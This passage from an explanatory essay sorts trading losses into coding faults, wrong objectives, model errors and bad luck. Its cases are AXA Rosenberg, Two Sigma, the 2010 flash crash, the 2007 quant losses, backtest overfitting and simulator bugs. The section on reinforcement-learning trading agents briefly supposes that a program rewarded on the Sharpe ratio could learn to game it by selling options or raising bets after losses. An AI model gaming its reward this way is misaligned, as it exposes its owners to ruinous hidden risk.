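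The $217 million was an estimate of the coding error's effect alone. A consultant worked out, month by month, how the error had changed each portfolio's exposure to risk and how that had affected its return. Like the $6 million in the earlier example, the figure is the amount saved by fixing the code and changing nothing else. The consultant found that the error caused losses in 608 of 1,421 portfolios and either had no effect on the others or made them money.

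The loss at Two Sigma, a hedge fund firm that manages more than $60 billion, came from changes to its trading models' settings. Global Trading, in *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*, reported that staff could freely edit a database of parameters for some live models. The firm kept the models' code in a secure file that only its engineers could update, but anyone with access to the database could change how the models behaved. Employees knew of the problem by March 2019, and Bloomberg Law, in *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025), reported that the firm took four years to deal with it.

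Unapproved changes at Two Sigma led to poor results that cost some clients $165 million, according to Investment Executive. The SEC (2025) announced that the firm had repaid that amount and would pay $90 million in penalties. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

If the specification includes the approved parameters, an unapproved change to them is an execution fault. But the employee who makes the change may be trying to improve a forecast, and if the new forecast is worse, the change also introduces a model error. The SEC's charges focused, much as Leveson's approach would, on the firm's failure to deal with a weakness it knew about, rather than on the changes alone or the quality of the forecasts.

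### Coding errors and failed forecasts in US law

In the United States, how a mistake is classified can determine who pays for it. An investment adviser owes its clients reasonable care and honest disclosure, but not correct market predictions, so clients usually have no claim if they lose money because an honest and careful forecast was wrong.

The SEC is stricter about trading errors, such as buying a share instead of selling it or trading the wrong amount. Pittman explains that the SEC believes clients should not bear these losses, so an adviser may have to pay even if it was not negligent. Contracts can change this, and many hedge funds compensate investors only for gross negligence.

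The reason for the difference is practical. The firm can compare a trading error with the original instruction and can often calculate the loss by reversing the trade. A failed forecast cannot be checked this way, because the adviser had no duty to make a particular forecast. A coding error in a model falls between the two. The firm knows what weight it meant to give each risk, but the wrong weight may affect many portfolios for years, and some of them will benefit.

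In the AXA Rosenberg case, the SEC treated the coding error much like a trading error. The repayment covered losses from 2007 onwards, including two years in which nobody at the firm knew about the bug. By contrast, the SEC apparently took no action against Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, although design errors in the fund's models arguably led to large losses.

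Pittman thinks the SEC was wrong to treat the two kinds of mistake differently. He sees a model as a form of research, so a programming slip is like an analyst using the wrong exchange rate. He adds that all complex software has bugs and that portfolio managers can still reject what a model recommends. He also argues that there is no perfect portfolio to measure the damage against. That is a good reason to distrust a precise figure such as $217 million, but it does not make the cause uncertain. A firm can know that its program gave a risk a hundredth of the intended weight without knowing which portfolio would have been best.

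Pittman discloses that he had represented AXA Rosenberg. He also acknowledges that most of the alleged violations concerned what the firm did after it found the error and what it had told clients about its controls. The case is therefore weak evidence that a firm would have to pay for a coding error it corrected and disclosed immediately. Because the firm settled, no court ruled on the SEC's reasoning.

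### What joint causes do to the three categories

Someone who favours the tests could accept nearly all of this. In the $10 million example, the investigator can repair the code without repairing the goal only because the two are separate. It is hard to say how much of the loss each fault caused, because they interact, but both are real and each has its own repair. The same is true of AXA Rosenberg, where neither correcting the percentages nor improving the assumption about cheap bank shares would have fixed the other fault. Joint causes are a good reason to stop looking for a single label, but a firm still needs the three categories to know what to repair.

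Perrow's accidents are harder to classify, because every firm's software may have followed its specification. Zave and Jackson's argument still leaves few possibilities for each firm's loss. A firm that relied on other firms to keep buying during a crash made a model error. If it had allowed for a crash of that size and accepted the risk, the loss was ordinary. These categories describe the firm's own loss fairly well, but they don't explain why the whole market fell.

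Missing safeguards are harder to handle because they do not fit any of the three categories. Suppose that in the $10 million example, a hard limit on total sales would have kept the loss to $1 million even with both faults. If the investigator counts the missing limit as a third cause, Shapley's method assigns about $3.8 million to the limit, $2.8 million to the goal and $2.3 million to the code. The code's share was $4 million before, although the code itself has not changed. A supplier who wanted to pay less could keep listing safeguards that the firm should have had as additional causes.

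That is a good reason to leave safeguards out when dividing up the loss, but not when deciding what to repair. The hard limit alone would have saved $9 million, more than repairing either the code or the goal.

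## Telling a wrong goal from a wrong model

Misspecified objectives and model errors are hard to tell apart. The best-known example is the automated sale of futures that helped start the flash crash of 6 May 2010. People still disagree about whether the seller set the wrong objective or misunderstood the market.

### The sale of 75,000 futures contracts

The seller was a mutual fund company that owned US shares and wanted protection against a further fall. It sold E-Mini futures, contracts each worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Selling these contracts makes money when the index falls, which offsets the loss on the shares.

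The main account of the sale is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the CFTC (the US futures regulator) and the SEC. The commissions themselves expressed no view on its findings. The company set an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

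The staff report does not name the seller, but officials identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post. Barclays Capital supplied the algorithm, and Waddell & Reed chose the settings. Officials did not explain why the company sold so quickly, but they speculated that it was because it was already late in the trading day.

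### Why the program sold faster as buyers withdrew

The market was already weak when the program started at 2:32 p.m. Since the morning, the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. High-frequency traders, firms that trade very quickly and rarely hold a large position for long, probably bought many of the program's first contracts. They built up a position of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally held.

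They then began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., they reduced their position by about 2,000 contracts but traded nearly 140,000, often with each other. All of this trading counted as volume in the program's formula. If fast traders pass the same 1,000 contracts around five times in a minute, they add 5,000 contracts to the volume. A program set to 9% will sell another 450 in the next minute, even though nobody has become more willing to hold the contracts.

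The problem was worst just before the market reached its low. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, that volume alone would require selling about 2,400 more contracts over the next minute. By then, the waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then recovered. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by that point, and it sold the rest by about 2:51 p.m. while prices were rising.

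### Did the instruction leave out price, or misjudge volume?

One reading is that the goal was wrong because it left out price. The company presumably wanted protection at a reasonable cost, but under its instruction any price was acceptable. The earlier sale supports this reading because it shows that the company had cared about price before.

The 9% limit may instead have been meant to protect the price. Traders often limit their share of volume because a busy market can usually absorb more sales. This works only if volume measures how much selling the market can absorb. On 6 May it did not, and the staff report warned that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign that a market can absorb large orders. If the limit was meant to protect the price, the company made a model error.

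Volume was a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for something harder to measure. Many trading goals use proxies. For example, a seller may aim to match the day's volume-weighted average price as a proxy for a fair price. But a very large sale pulls this average down. If the sale lowers the average from $50 to $48 and the seller receives $47.95, the seller misses the target by only 5 cents but gets $2.05 less than the original $50.

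Every proxy depends on the factual assumption that it moves with whatever it stands for, so a bad proxy can look like either a wrong goal or a wrong belief. To tell which it is, an investigator can keep the instruction unchanged, suppose that the assumption had been true, and ask whether the owner would have accepted the result. This applies the owner test from the earlier sequence to an imaginary market in which the forecast test would have found no fault.

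In that imaginary market, volume would have fallen as buyers withdrew. If it had dropped from 10,000 contracts a minute to 1,000, the program would have cut its sales from 900 a minute to 90. The sale would have taken longer, which the instruction allowed, and would probably have been cheap. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) reported an average volume of 2.4 million contracts a day over the previous three days, so the order was about 3% of a normal day's volume. With a daily volatility of 2%, the square-root law and the constant from Tokyo shares would predict a market impact of about 0.3%.

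The company would almost certainly have accepted that cost, so the test points to a model error. The 9% limit also supports this conclusion, because a company that cared only about speed would have had little reason to tie its sales to volume.

But prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to the sale. Suppose volume had measured capacity perfectly, and bad news from Europe had cut the index by 5%, with plenty of buyers at the new price. The program would have kept selling, which might have suited a company that wanted protection, since the news made protection more urgent. A company that only needed to raise cash within a month might have preferred to wait, and its instruction would then have been wrong even though its beliefs about volume were true.

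The answer also depends on how confident the company was in its assumption:

| What the company believed | Was it true? | Would the company have accepted the risk? | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume always measures capacity | No | – | Model error |
| Volume usually measures capacity, but it may fail badly in a crisis | Yes | Yes | Ordinary loss |
| Volume usually measures capacity, but it may fail badly in a crisis | Yes | No | Misspecified objective |

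The orders would be the same in all three rows. A company that knew the proxy could fail might still have forgotten to include a price limit, so model error is only the more likely explanation.

### How far did the sale cause the crash?

The staff report attributed the crash to a large sale in an already stressed market. Researchers have since tested that account with different data and disagree about which part matters most.

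Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records of every regular E-Mini trade during the main trading hours of 3–6 May, including account numbers. They sorted the 15,422 accounts active on the day of the crash into six groups, one of which contained 16 high-frequency traders. These traders' positions followed much the same pattern as on the previous three days and rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts. The researchers concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

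When only a few buy orders remain at a price, a high-frequency trader can sell to those buyers and immediately offer to buy at the next price down. On the three days before the 6 May crash, high-frequency traders made 55% of the aggressive sales in the last 100 contracts before a price drop, compared with 34% of aggressive sales overall. On 6 May the figures were lower, at 39% and 26%. These traders therefore continued the practice during the crash, but they did not become more dominant.

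Kirilenko and colleagues point to an imbalance between longer-term sellers and buyers as the trigger. While prices were falling, the sellers sold a net 83,599 contracts, and the buyers bought a net 49,665. The program sold 35,000 contracts, about 42% of that net selling, so more than half came from other sellers.

The same researchers found that trading volume during the crash was about 14 times the size of the sell program, and they treat this as a sign of how markets absorb a large order. The ratio is weak evidence that the program caused the volume, because when a program sells 9% of volume, total volume is always about 11 times its sales, whatever the reason for the trading.

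Their agreement with the staff report is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because the report drew on an early version of their analysis. They acknowledge that other researchers will probably never be able to check their results because the data are confidential.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, tested the US government's claim that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. They used data that others can buy, which show waiting orders as well as completed trades, timed to the millisecond. They estimated that orders like his would typically move the price by about a hundredth of a basis point (a basis point is 0.01%), while the market fell by about 500 basis points. They concluded that Sarao probably did not cause the crash, and that the large sale and the unsettled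 market were enough to explain it.

However, a sufficient explanation may not be the only possible one. Aldrich and colleagues also built a simulation with two fast traders, who sell whenever the price has recently dropped by two steps, and a third trader who represents everyone else. They counted a price change of more than 5% within about a minute as a crash, and ran 100 simulations for each setting, with and without extra selling to represent the sale.

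| How often the ordinary trader was chosen to act | Crashes without the sale | Crashes with the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 20% | 72% | 85% |
| 5% | 87% | 95% |

The sale made a crash more likely at every level shown, but the absence of ordinary traders mattered more. When the ordinary trader acted half the time, most simulated markets crashed even without the sale.

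The simulation is only a rough guide to 2010, because the fast traders' rule almost guarantees a crash once ordinary traders leave. It also represents the sale as a fixed increase in selling, so it cannot test the feedback between volume and the program's speed. Aldrich and colleagues accept that other models could produce similar crashes, and that nobody can rerun the day or inspect all the algorithms that were active.

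A third explanation is that a link between markets broke. Normally, when E-Mini futures become cheap in Chicago, arbitrageurs buy them and sell the equivalent shares or funds in New York, so the Chicago seller benefits indirectly from buyers in New York. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that this link broke. They put the break at about 2:44:27 p.m., a minute before the E-Mini reached its low. They used order data sampled every 25 milliseconds and records from Waddell & Reed, according to Aldrich and colleagues.

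In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website, one of them added that the stocks whose prices first diverged between markets were also the first to crash. This fits their explanation, though a sudden withdrawal of traders could have caused both the divergence and the crash. Aldrich and colleagues measured the link differently, by how quickly orders in New York responded to price changes in Chicago. They found that orders responded normally until the five-second pause and then stopped doing so for several minutes.

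If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, the seller's false assumption was specifically that trading volume in Chicago indicated how much its program could sell there. Much of Chicago's usual capacity came from buyers elsewhere, and that capacity could disappear while local volume was still rising.

### What the seller lost and what everyone else lost

The dispute about the crash is partly separate from the question of whether the seller's goal was wrong. The seller's cost was far smaller than the fall in the whole market. The E-Mini fell about 5.1% between the start of the sale and the low, so selling every contract at the low would have brought in about $210 million less than selling at the starting price. The company's actual cost must have been lower, because it sold about 40,000 of its contracts while prices were recovering.

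Some of that cost may not have come from the instruction, since prices were already falling before the sale and might have kept falling without it. Menkveld and Yueshen conclude that such a crash can be extremely costly for a large seller who relies on one market.

Some other people lost money when their stop-loss orders sold their shares at a fraction of the normal price, sometimes for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash, but they did not cancel sales at smaller discounts.

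The owner test should include these losses only if the seller cared about them. A company might reasonably decide that immediate protection was worth $50 million, and its instruction would then have served its goal even if the sale badly damaged the market. A regulator could still object to the instruction, but on behalf of the public rather than the company.

### The Sharpe ratio as a wrong goal

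An objective is more clearly misspecified if it fails even when its owner knows everything relevant about the market. The Sharpe ratio can be such an objective, although one popular kind of example is less clear than it looks.

Suppose a strategy gains 1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses everything in the other. Its expected monthly return is slightly negative:

0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 100% = −0.01%

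Yet it has about a 70% chance (0.99³⁶) of going three years without a loss. It would then show a gain of 43% with no variation, so its measured Sharpe ratio would be higher than that of any normal strategy. A program that searched for the best three-year record would probably choose it.

The strategy's true Sharpe ratio is below zero, even with a risk-free rate of zero. If the owner wanted a high true ratio and assumed that three years of data were enough to estimate it, the mistake was a model error. The objective was misspecified only if the owner had told the program to maximise the ratio in that data.

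In the next example the owner knows the exact odds, so there is no false belief to blame. The risk-free rate is again zero.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible monthly results | Gains 11% or loses 9%, with equal chances | Gains 2% in 99 months out of 100, loses 98% in the other |
| Average monthly return | 1% | 1% |
| Standard deviation | 10% | 9.95% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.100 | 0.101 |
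| Long-run growth per month | 0.5% | −1.9% |
| Chance of losing 98% in a single month within ten years | 0% | 70% |

A program that maximises the Sharpe ratio will choose B, even though B will probably ruin its owner within ten years. The program has no bug and the forecasts are perfect. Almost any owner would reject the result, so the objective is misspecified.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues showed in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007) that fund managers can exploit this weakness without any skill at predicting prices. They can sell options, collecting small regular payments in exchange for occasional large losses. They can also adjust their risk partway through a period, taking less after good luck to protect a good ratio and more after bad luck. A program that learns to maximise the ratio could discover the same tricks, including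 the dangerous one of increasing its bets after a loss.

Their solution was a measure that resembles an average of the owner's satisfaction with each return and weights large losses much more heavily than equally large gains. A manager with no special information cannot raise their expected score by such tricks. However, the strategy that gains 1% a month would still score well in any three-year period without a disaster, because no measure based only on past returns can include a loss that has not happened yet.

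The owner in the table had the wrong goal, because they knew the odds and still chose the Sharpe ratio, a formula that ignored the difference between many moderate losses and one ruinous loss. If the owner had instead chosen the ratio because they assumed returns follow a normal curve, the fault would be a false belief about returns. The ratio works well when that assumption holds, since the standard deviation then describes the risk fully.

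Optimisation can also make the assumption false. Returns may look fairly normal across a firm's existing strategies, but an optimiser that searches thousands of alternatives for the highest ratio will tend to find strategies whose returns are not. Something similar happened in May 2010, when the program's own sales probably helped weaken the link between volume and the market's capacity.

### Reward functions for trading agents

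The choice of goal matters especially in reinforcement learning, where a program tries different actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. The developer writes a reward function, a formula that scores the program after each step. In trading, the score might be profit, profit minus a penalty for risk, or the change in the program's Sharpe ratio.

The last of these is known as the differential Sharpe ratio. With a risk-free rate of zero, the reward for a return R is proportional to

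B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)

where A is the average of past returns and B is the average of their squares. Suppose a program has earned an average of 1% a month with a standard deviation of 2%. Measured in percentages, A is 1 and B is 5. The reward rises until the month's return reaches 5% and then starts to fall, because a very large gain increases the standard deviation. A gain of 10% earns the same reward as no gain at all.

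This could be sensible if very large gains were a sign that the program was risking very large losses. But the program could also learn from this reward to avoid opportunities with a large possible gain and no possible loss, which few owners would want.

The best way to measure the effect of a reward is to change only the reward. Moody, Wu and colleagues (1998) did this in controlled experiments, reported in *Performance Functions and Reinforcement Learning for Trading Systems and Portfolios*. Programs that bet on rising or falling prices had more consistent results when they learned from the differential Sharpe ratio than when they learned from profit. Programs that managed a portfolio also earned better returns for the risk they took when they learned from the ratio.

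These results show that the reward affects what a program learns, but they don't show that the Sharpe ratio is the right goal. A program trained on a risk-adjusted reward has an advantage when researchers judge it by risk-adjusted returns. Success in ordinary conditions also doesn't show how a program would behave if it could sell options or take other risks that rarely cause a loss.

To separate a wrong goal from a wrong model, a developer could extend this kind of experiment by training four versions of the same program, one for each combination of original or revised reward and original or corrected market simulation. If correcting the simulation alone gives acceptable results, the loss came from a model error. If it doesn't, but revising the reward alone does, the objective was misspecified. If only the version with both changes behaves well, both faults were present. The developer would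 need to test all four versions in the same realistic market, and the owner would have to decide what counts as acceptable before seeing the results.

### Evidence that would settle the question

An investigator of the May 2010 sale would have to rely on what the people who arranged it wrote at the time. The most useful record would be a forecast of the sale's cost. A forecast of about 0.3% would suggest that the company trusted the 9% limit to protect the price, which would make the loss a model error.

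The origin of the 9% figure would also matter. If Barclays had recommended it to limit market impact, or if someone at Waddell & Reed had given that reason in an email, then Waddell & Reed was relying on volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. The algorithm's settings might show whether it offered a price limit and whether the user deliberately turned it off. A blank price-limit field would be weaker evidence than a limit deliberately turned off, because the user might have forgotten to fill it in.

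The investigator should also find out why the earlier sale took more than five hours. If the company had sold slowly because it insisted on a good price, and its needs had not changed by 6 May, then leaving out price was probably a mistake about the goal. If the company had just been in less of a hurry, the earlier sale is little evidence of what it wanted this time.

Finally, the investigator could use the order log to work out the company's actual cost and compare it with the most the company had been willing to pay. Suppose the company had expected to lose 3% on the sale and went ahead because it feared a much larger fall. If the sale cost 2%, the company got the protection it wanted for less than it had agreed to pay, whatever happened to the rest of the market.

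## Telling a wrong model from bad luck

When the goal is clear and the code works, a loss comes from either a model error or bad luck, and the orders look the same in both cases. An investigator has to use statistics to distinguish the two, which often requires years of results.

If returns are normally distributed and the risk-free rate is zero, the earlier strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money in about one year in six, so it has an 82% chance of at least one losing year in ten. A firm that runs 100 independent strategies of this quality should expect about 16 to lose money in any given year, even if none of them has a fault.

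Now suppose the strategy stops working and its true ratio falls to zero. The firm can only measure the ratio from past returns, which partly depend on luck. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the standard error, or typical size of the luck, as approximately

√[(1 + SR²/2q) / y]

where SR is the true annual ratio, q is the number of returns per year and y is the number of years. With daily returns and a ratio near 1, this is almost exactly 1/√y. The strategy's measured ratio will now average 0, which is 1 below what the firm expects. After one year, the standard error is also 1, so the shortfall is unremarkable. After four years, the standard error is 0.5 and the average shortfall reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for doubting that luck explains a result.

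| Ratio the firm expects | Chance of a losing year if the firm is right | Time for the average shortfall to reach two standard errors if the true ratio is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 16 years |
| 1 | 16% | 4 years |
| 2 | 2% | 1 year |
| 10 | Almost none | About 10 trading days |

After four years, half of all worthless strategies will still be above the threshold through luck. A firm that wanted to catch 90% of them would have to wait almost 11 years. Using daily profits instead of monthly ones wouldn't shorten the wait, because when the true ratio is zero, the standard error depends only on the number of years. The fast strategies in the last row are easier to judge because their expected profits are so large compared with their daily variation.

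### The best of 45 worthless strategies

The strategy in that example worked at first. Many others never work, but firms trade them because they did well in a backtest. Backtest overfitting happens when a researcher tries many versions of a strategy on the same past data and keeps the one that happened to fit best.

Suppose a researcher tests N independent strategies, all with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Each measured ratio is a random draw from a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√y. The expected ratio of the best one is approximately

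(1/√y) × [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p, e is about 2.718, and γ, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, is about 0.577.

With 45 strategies, one draw in 45 should land above 2.01 standard deviations, which is Z⁻¹(1 − 1/45). The best draw is usually a little higher. The formula also uses 2.40, which only one draw in about 122 exceeds, and puts the expected best draw 57.7% of the way from 2.01 to 2.40, at 2.24. With five years of data, one standard deviation is 1/√5, or 0.447, so the best of the 45 worthless strategies has an expected ratio of 2.24 × 0.447 = 1.00.

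A researcher with two years of data needs only seven trials to reach the same ratio. A strategy with seven on/off settings has 128 versions, and on one year of data the best of 128 worthless strategies has an expected ratio above 2.6.

Bailey and colleagues also tried this on a simulated price that moved entirely at random for 1,000 days, or about four years. They searched 8,800 rules for trading once a month, varying the day of purchase, the holding period, the loss that would trigger a sale, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that didn't adjust for the search gave a less than 1% chance that the rule's true ratio was below zero.

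Testing the winning strategy on one further year, as *Algorithmic Trading Review* did, is a weak check because a worthless strategy has an even chance of making money before costs in any one year. If the strategy fails, the researcher may adjust its settings and test it on the same year again, which makes that year part of the search.

Losses from an overfitted strategy come from a model error, because the strategy relies on a false belief about its profits. If its true Sharpe ratio is zero, it will break even on average before trading costs and lose money after them. Bailey and colleagues showed that it can do worse when bad periods tend to follow good ones. They simulated random returns, adjusted each series to have the same average over the whole period, and found that the strategies with the best first halves had the worst second halves. That adjustment makes a reversal almost inevitable,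 so the result does not show how often reversals happen in real markets.

They also suspect that most strategies with excellent backtests combine a real insight with some overfitting. A strategy with a backtested ratio of 1.5 and a true ratio of 0.5 would still make money on average, but a firm would probably borrow too much to trade it. A bad year could then include both an ordinary loss and the extra loss from borrowing on a false forecast.

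### The deflated Sharpe ratio

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado, two of the same researchers, proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio as a correction for this kind of search. According to Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, it raises the standard that a reported ratio has to meet, depending on the number of trials and the shape of the returns. In the simplest case, with normal returns, the calculation starts from

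(measured ratio − expected best ratio of N worthless strategies) / standard error

and converts the answer into a probability using the normal curve. Despite its name, the deflated ratio is therefore a level of confidence between 0% and 100%.

The seasonal rule had a measured ratio of 1.27 over about four years, which gives a standard error of 0.5. The confidence it deserves depends heavily on the number of independent trials:

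| Independent trials | Expected best ratio if all are worthless | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 83% |
| 100 | 1.27 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 24% |

An investigator therefore needs to know how many strategies the researcher tried, how much their ratios varied, and how long the record is. The investigator also needs to know whether large losses are more common than large gains and how often extreme returns occur, because rare, large losses increase the standard error.

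The number of trials is the hardest to find. Researchers rarely report it, and 8,800 rules amount to fewer than 8,800 independent trials, since buying on the 11th day of the month gives much the same result as buying on the 12th. Bailey and colleagues suggest statistical methods for estimating how many independent trials a set of similar ones is equivalent to. Even a complete log would omit other people's trials. If a firm copies a strategy from a published article, its log may show one trial, although the article may have been published only because its author was the luckiest of hundreds who looked for a pattern.

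### The quantitative funds in August 2007

During the week of 6 August 2007, several successful hedge funds that chose shares by computer had record losses. Most were market-neutral, meaning they held some shares and bet against others so that a rise or fall in the whole market would have little effect on them. The press reported that they had lost between 5% and 30% for the month so far. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, which ran one of the worst-hit funds, said there had been 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row.

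Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple market-neutral strategy on more than 3,000 US shares. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. The size of each position was proportional to the gap:

weight of share i = −(1/N) × (yesterday's return on share i − yesterday's average return)

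The strategy makes money when yesterday's price moves reverse, and loses when they continue. Before trading costs, its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, as more money went into similar strategies. A fund could have offset this decline by borrowing. Khandani and Lo estimated that it would have needed total positions of about eight times its capital in 2006 to match its 1998 returns. They repeated the simulation with this much leverage.

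| Date | Simulated strategy | With 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The strategy lost 6.85% without leverage over the three losing days. Its daily standard deviation in 2006 had been 0.52%, so the loss was 7.6 standard deviations for a three-day period. If returns had followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, such a loss would occur less than once in 100 billion years.

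Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund sold its portfolio in a hurry. When such a fund sells the shares it holds and buys back those it has bet against, the first group falls in price and the second rises, so other funds with similar positions lose on both. If those funds then reduce their positions, they push prices further in the same directions.

Several facts support this explanation. The S&P 500 rose on 7 and 8 August, so a general fall in the market cannot explain those losses. The simulated losses were largest among small and medium-sized companies, where this kind of strategy was profitable enough to attract funds and the shares were easy enough to trade. The timing also fits, because funds were finishing their July accounts and may have needed cash after losses on mortgage investments. Above all, prices largely recovered on 10 August, and a lasting change in the value of the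 shares would not have reversed so quickly.

Khandani and Lo examined the timing more closely in a second paper, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, using about 805 million trades from July to September. They found a short burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market open until 1 p.m. They also found signs that firms that normally buy from hurried sellers began withdrawing money from the market on 8 August. Their earlier estimate, based on daily prices, had put most of the selling on 7–9 August.

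All of this is indirect evidence about a group of funds. It can't show who sold first, or whether a lender forced the sale or the fund chose to reduce its risk. It also can't show why any one fund lost money. A fund that lost 9% that week could have had a software bug or a bad model of its own, and it would have looked like the rest from outside. Even the people at the funds may not have known. Khandani and Lo wrote in their first paper that some of those involved knew what had happened, but they withdrew this claim in their second.

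### Was crowding a model error?

Crowding means that many investors hold similar positions and may all want to sell at once. Experts disagreed about whether the funds should have expected its effects. Khandani and Lo quote a study by Goldman Sachs Asset Management, which managed one of the funds that lost heavily. The firm concluded that there had been no obvious warning signs and that nobody could have forecast the scale of the selling. Khandani and Lo also quote an analyst called Rothman, who blamed the funds' risk models for leaving out the possibility that losses could spread from one quantitative fund to another.

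There had been some signs of crowding. Funds in the relevant categories of one database held over $160 billion at the start of 2007, and the simulated strategy's returns had been falling for years. These signs did not point to a particular week. The simulated strategy had also done well for most of August 1998, when forced selling ruined funds that traded bonds, so a properly run backtest could have made such a crisis look harmless.

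A risk model has to estimate how likely a loss of a given size is, but not when it will happen. A fund that treated the events of August 2007 as practically impossible had a false belief about its risks, and its loss came from a model error. If the mistake was reasonable, the people who built the model deserve less blame, but the model error still caused the loss.

For a fund whose investors had knowingly accepted this risk, the loss was ordinary. Khandani and Lo reach a similar conclusion, comparing these strategies with selling insurance against natural disasters, which brings in small, steady payments and occasionally leads to a large loss. They reject the defence that a strategy is sound except when a 25-standard-deviation event occurs. If such events occur, either extreme returns are more common than the model assumes, or the standard deviation sometimes rises sharply.

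Some funds also made a temporary loss permanent by selling. With 8:1 leverage, a fund that held its positions all week would have lost about 5.5%, while one that sold everything on Thursday evening would have lost about 24%. If the fund sold because it thought prices would keep falling, that forecast was another model error. If its lenders demanded their money back, the fund had to sell by then, and its mistake was assuming the loans would last through a crisis.

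### Errors in the simulator

A model error is also easy to confuse with faulty software. A strategy may make money in a backtest and lose money in the market because the backtesting program has a bug, but the firm may conclude that it overfitted the strategy or that the market has changed.

Yin and colleagues tested this by running 15 strategies through five backtesting programs, four of them open-source and one their own. They divided 180 large US companies into 30 groups of six and used daily prices from 2020 to 2024. Every program used the same strategies, data and trading costs. The costs ranged from zero to 0.60% of each trade's value.

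All five programs gave exactly the same result for the one strategy with no trading costs, which switched daily between two shares. Their results differed once trades had a cost. For 12 of the 15 strategies, including the one without costs, the largest difference in total return between any two programs was under 0.5%. It reached 3.71% for a strategy that replaced its whole portfolio every month at a cost of 0.36% per trade. For every strategy, the sign of the Sharpe ratio was the same in all five programs.

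Yin and colleagues equate the 3.71% with about $37 million a year on a $1 billion portfolio. That annual estimate is too high because the 3.71% describes total returns over five years. They also report that the five programs' total returns for this strategy differed by at most 1.04 percentage points, which would be about $10 million over the whole period.

The bugs they found while setting up the programs were more serious than these differences. Backtrader, one of the open-source programs, divides the user's commission rate by 100 unless the user changes a setting. Someone who enters 0.0018, meaning 0.18%, gets a backtest with a commission of 0.0018%. A strategy that sells and replaces its whole portfolio every month trades 24 times its value each year, so the true cost would be about 4.3% a year and the simulated cost about 0.04%. If the strategy gains 3% a year before costs, the backtest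 shows a profit of almost 3%, but the firm loses about 1.3%.

Backtrader also rejected some purchases because it had not yet processed the sales that would pay for them. Before the researchers fixed both bugs, its result for the commission-free strategy differed from the other programs' results by 97%. The rejected purchases presumably caused this, since charging a hundredth of the correct commission would not affect a strategy that paid none. Another program, NautilusTrader, stopped after 62 of the 1,258 trading days without reporting an error.

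In the commission example, the live trading program would pass the order test, because it would send exactly the orders in its specification. The investigator has to apply the same test to the simulator. The firm specified a cost of 0.18% and the simulator used a hundredth of that, so the false forecast began with an execution fault in the research software. Looking for a better strategy will not help the firm while its simulator still undercharges for every trade.

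These results come from simple simulations in which every trade took place at the closing price, costs were a fixed percentage, and no trade had any market impact. Results may differ more between programs that have to estimate impact. The exact match without costs also comes from a single simple strategy, so it does not prove that the programs' results would match for every complicated one.

### Haim Bodek and the undocumented order type

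The opposite mistake is to look for a bug when the program is working correctly. Haim Bodek, a former head of electronic volatility trading at the bank UBS, founded the firm Trading Machines in 2007. Its software had been profitable but began to lose money in 2009. Bodek traced the losses to an order type that other trading firms were using to gain an advantage, rather than to a coding error. An order type specifies how an exchange should handle an order, and this one did not appear in the exchange's documentation.

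Suppose a program relies on the rule that the earliest order at each price trades first, but competitors can use a special order type to move ahead of its orders. They will take many of the good trades, and the program will get more of the trades that nobody else wants, often just before the price moves against it. The program will still follow its specification, and a simulator that uses the exchange's published rules will show a profit. This is a model error because the firm's knowledge of the environment, which Zave and Jackson call K, is false.

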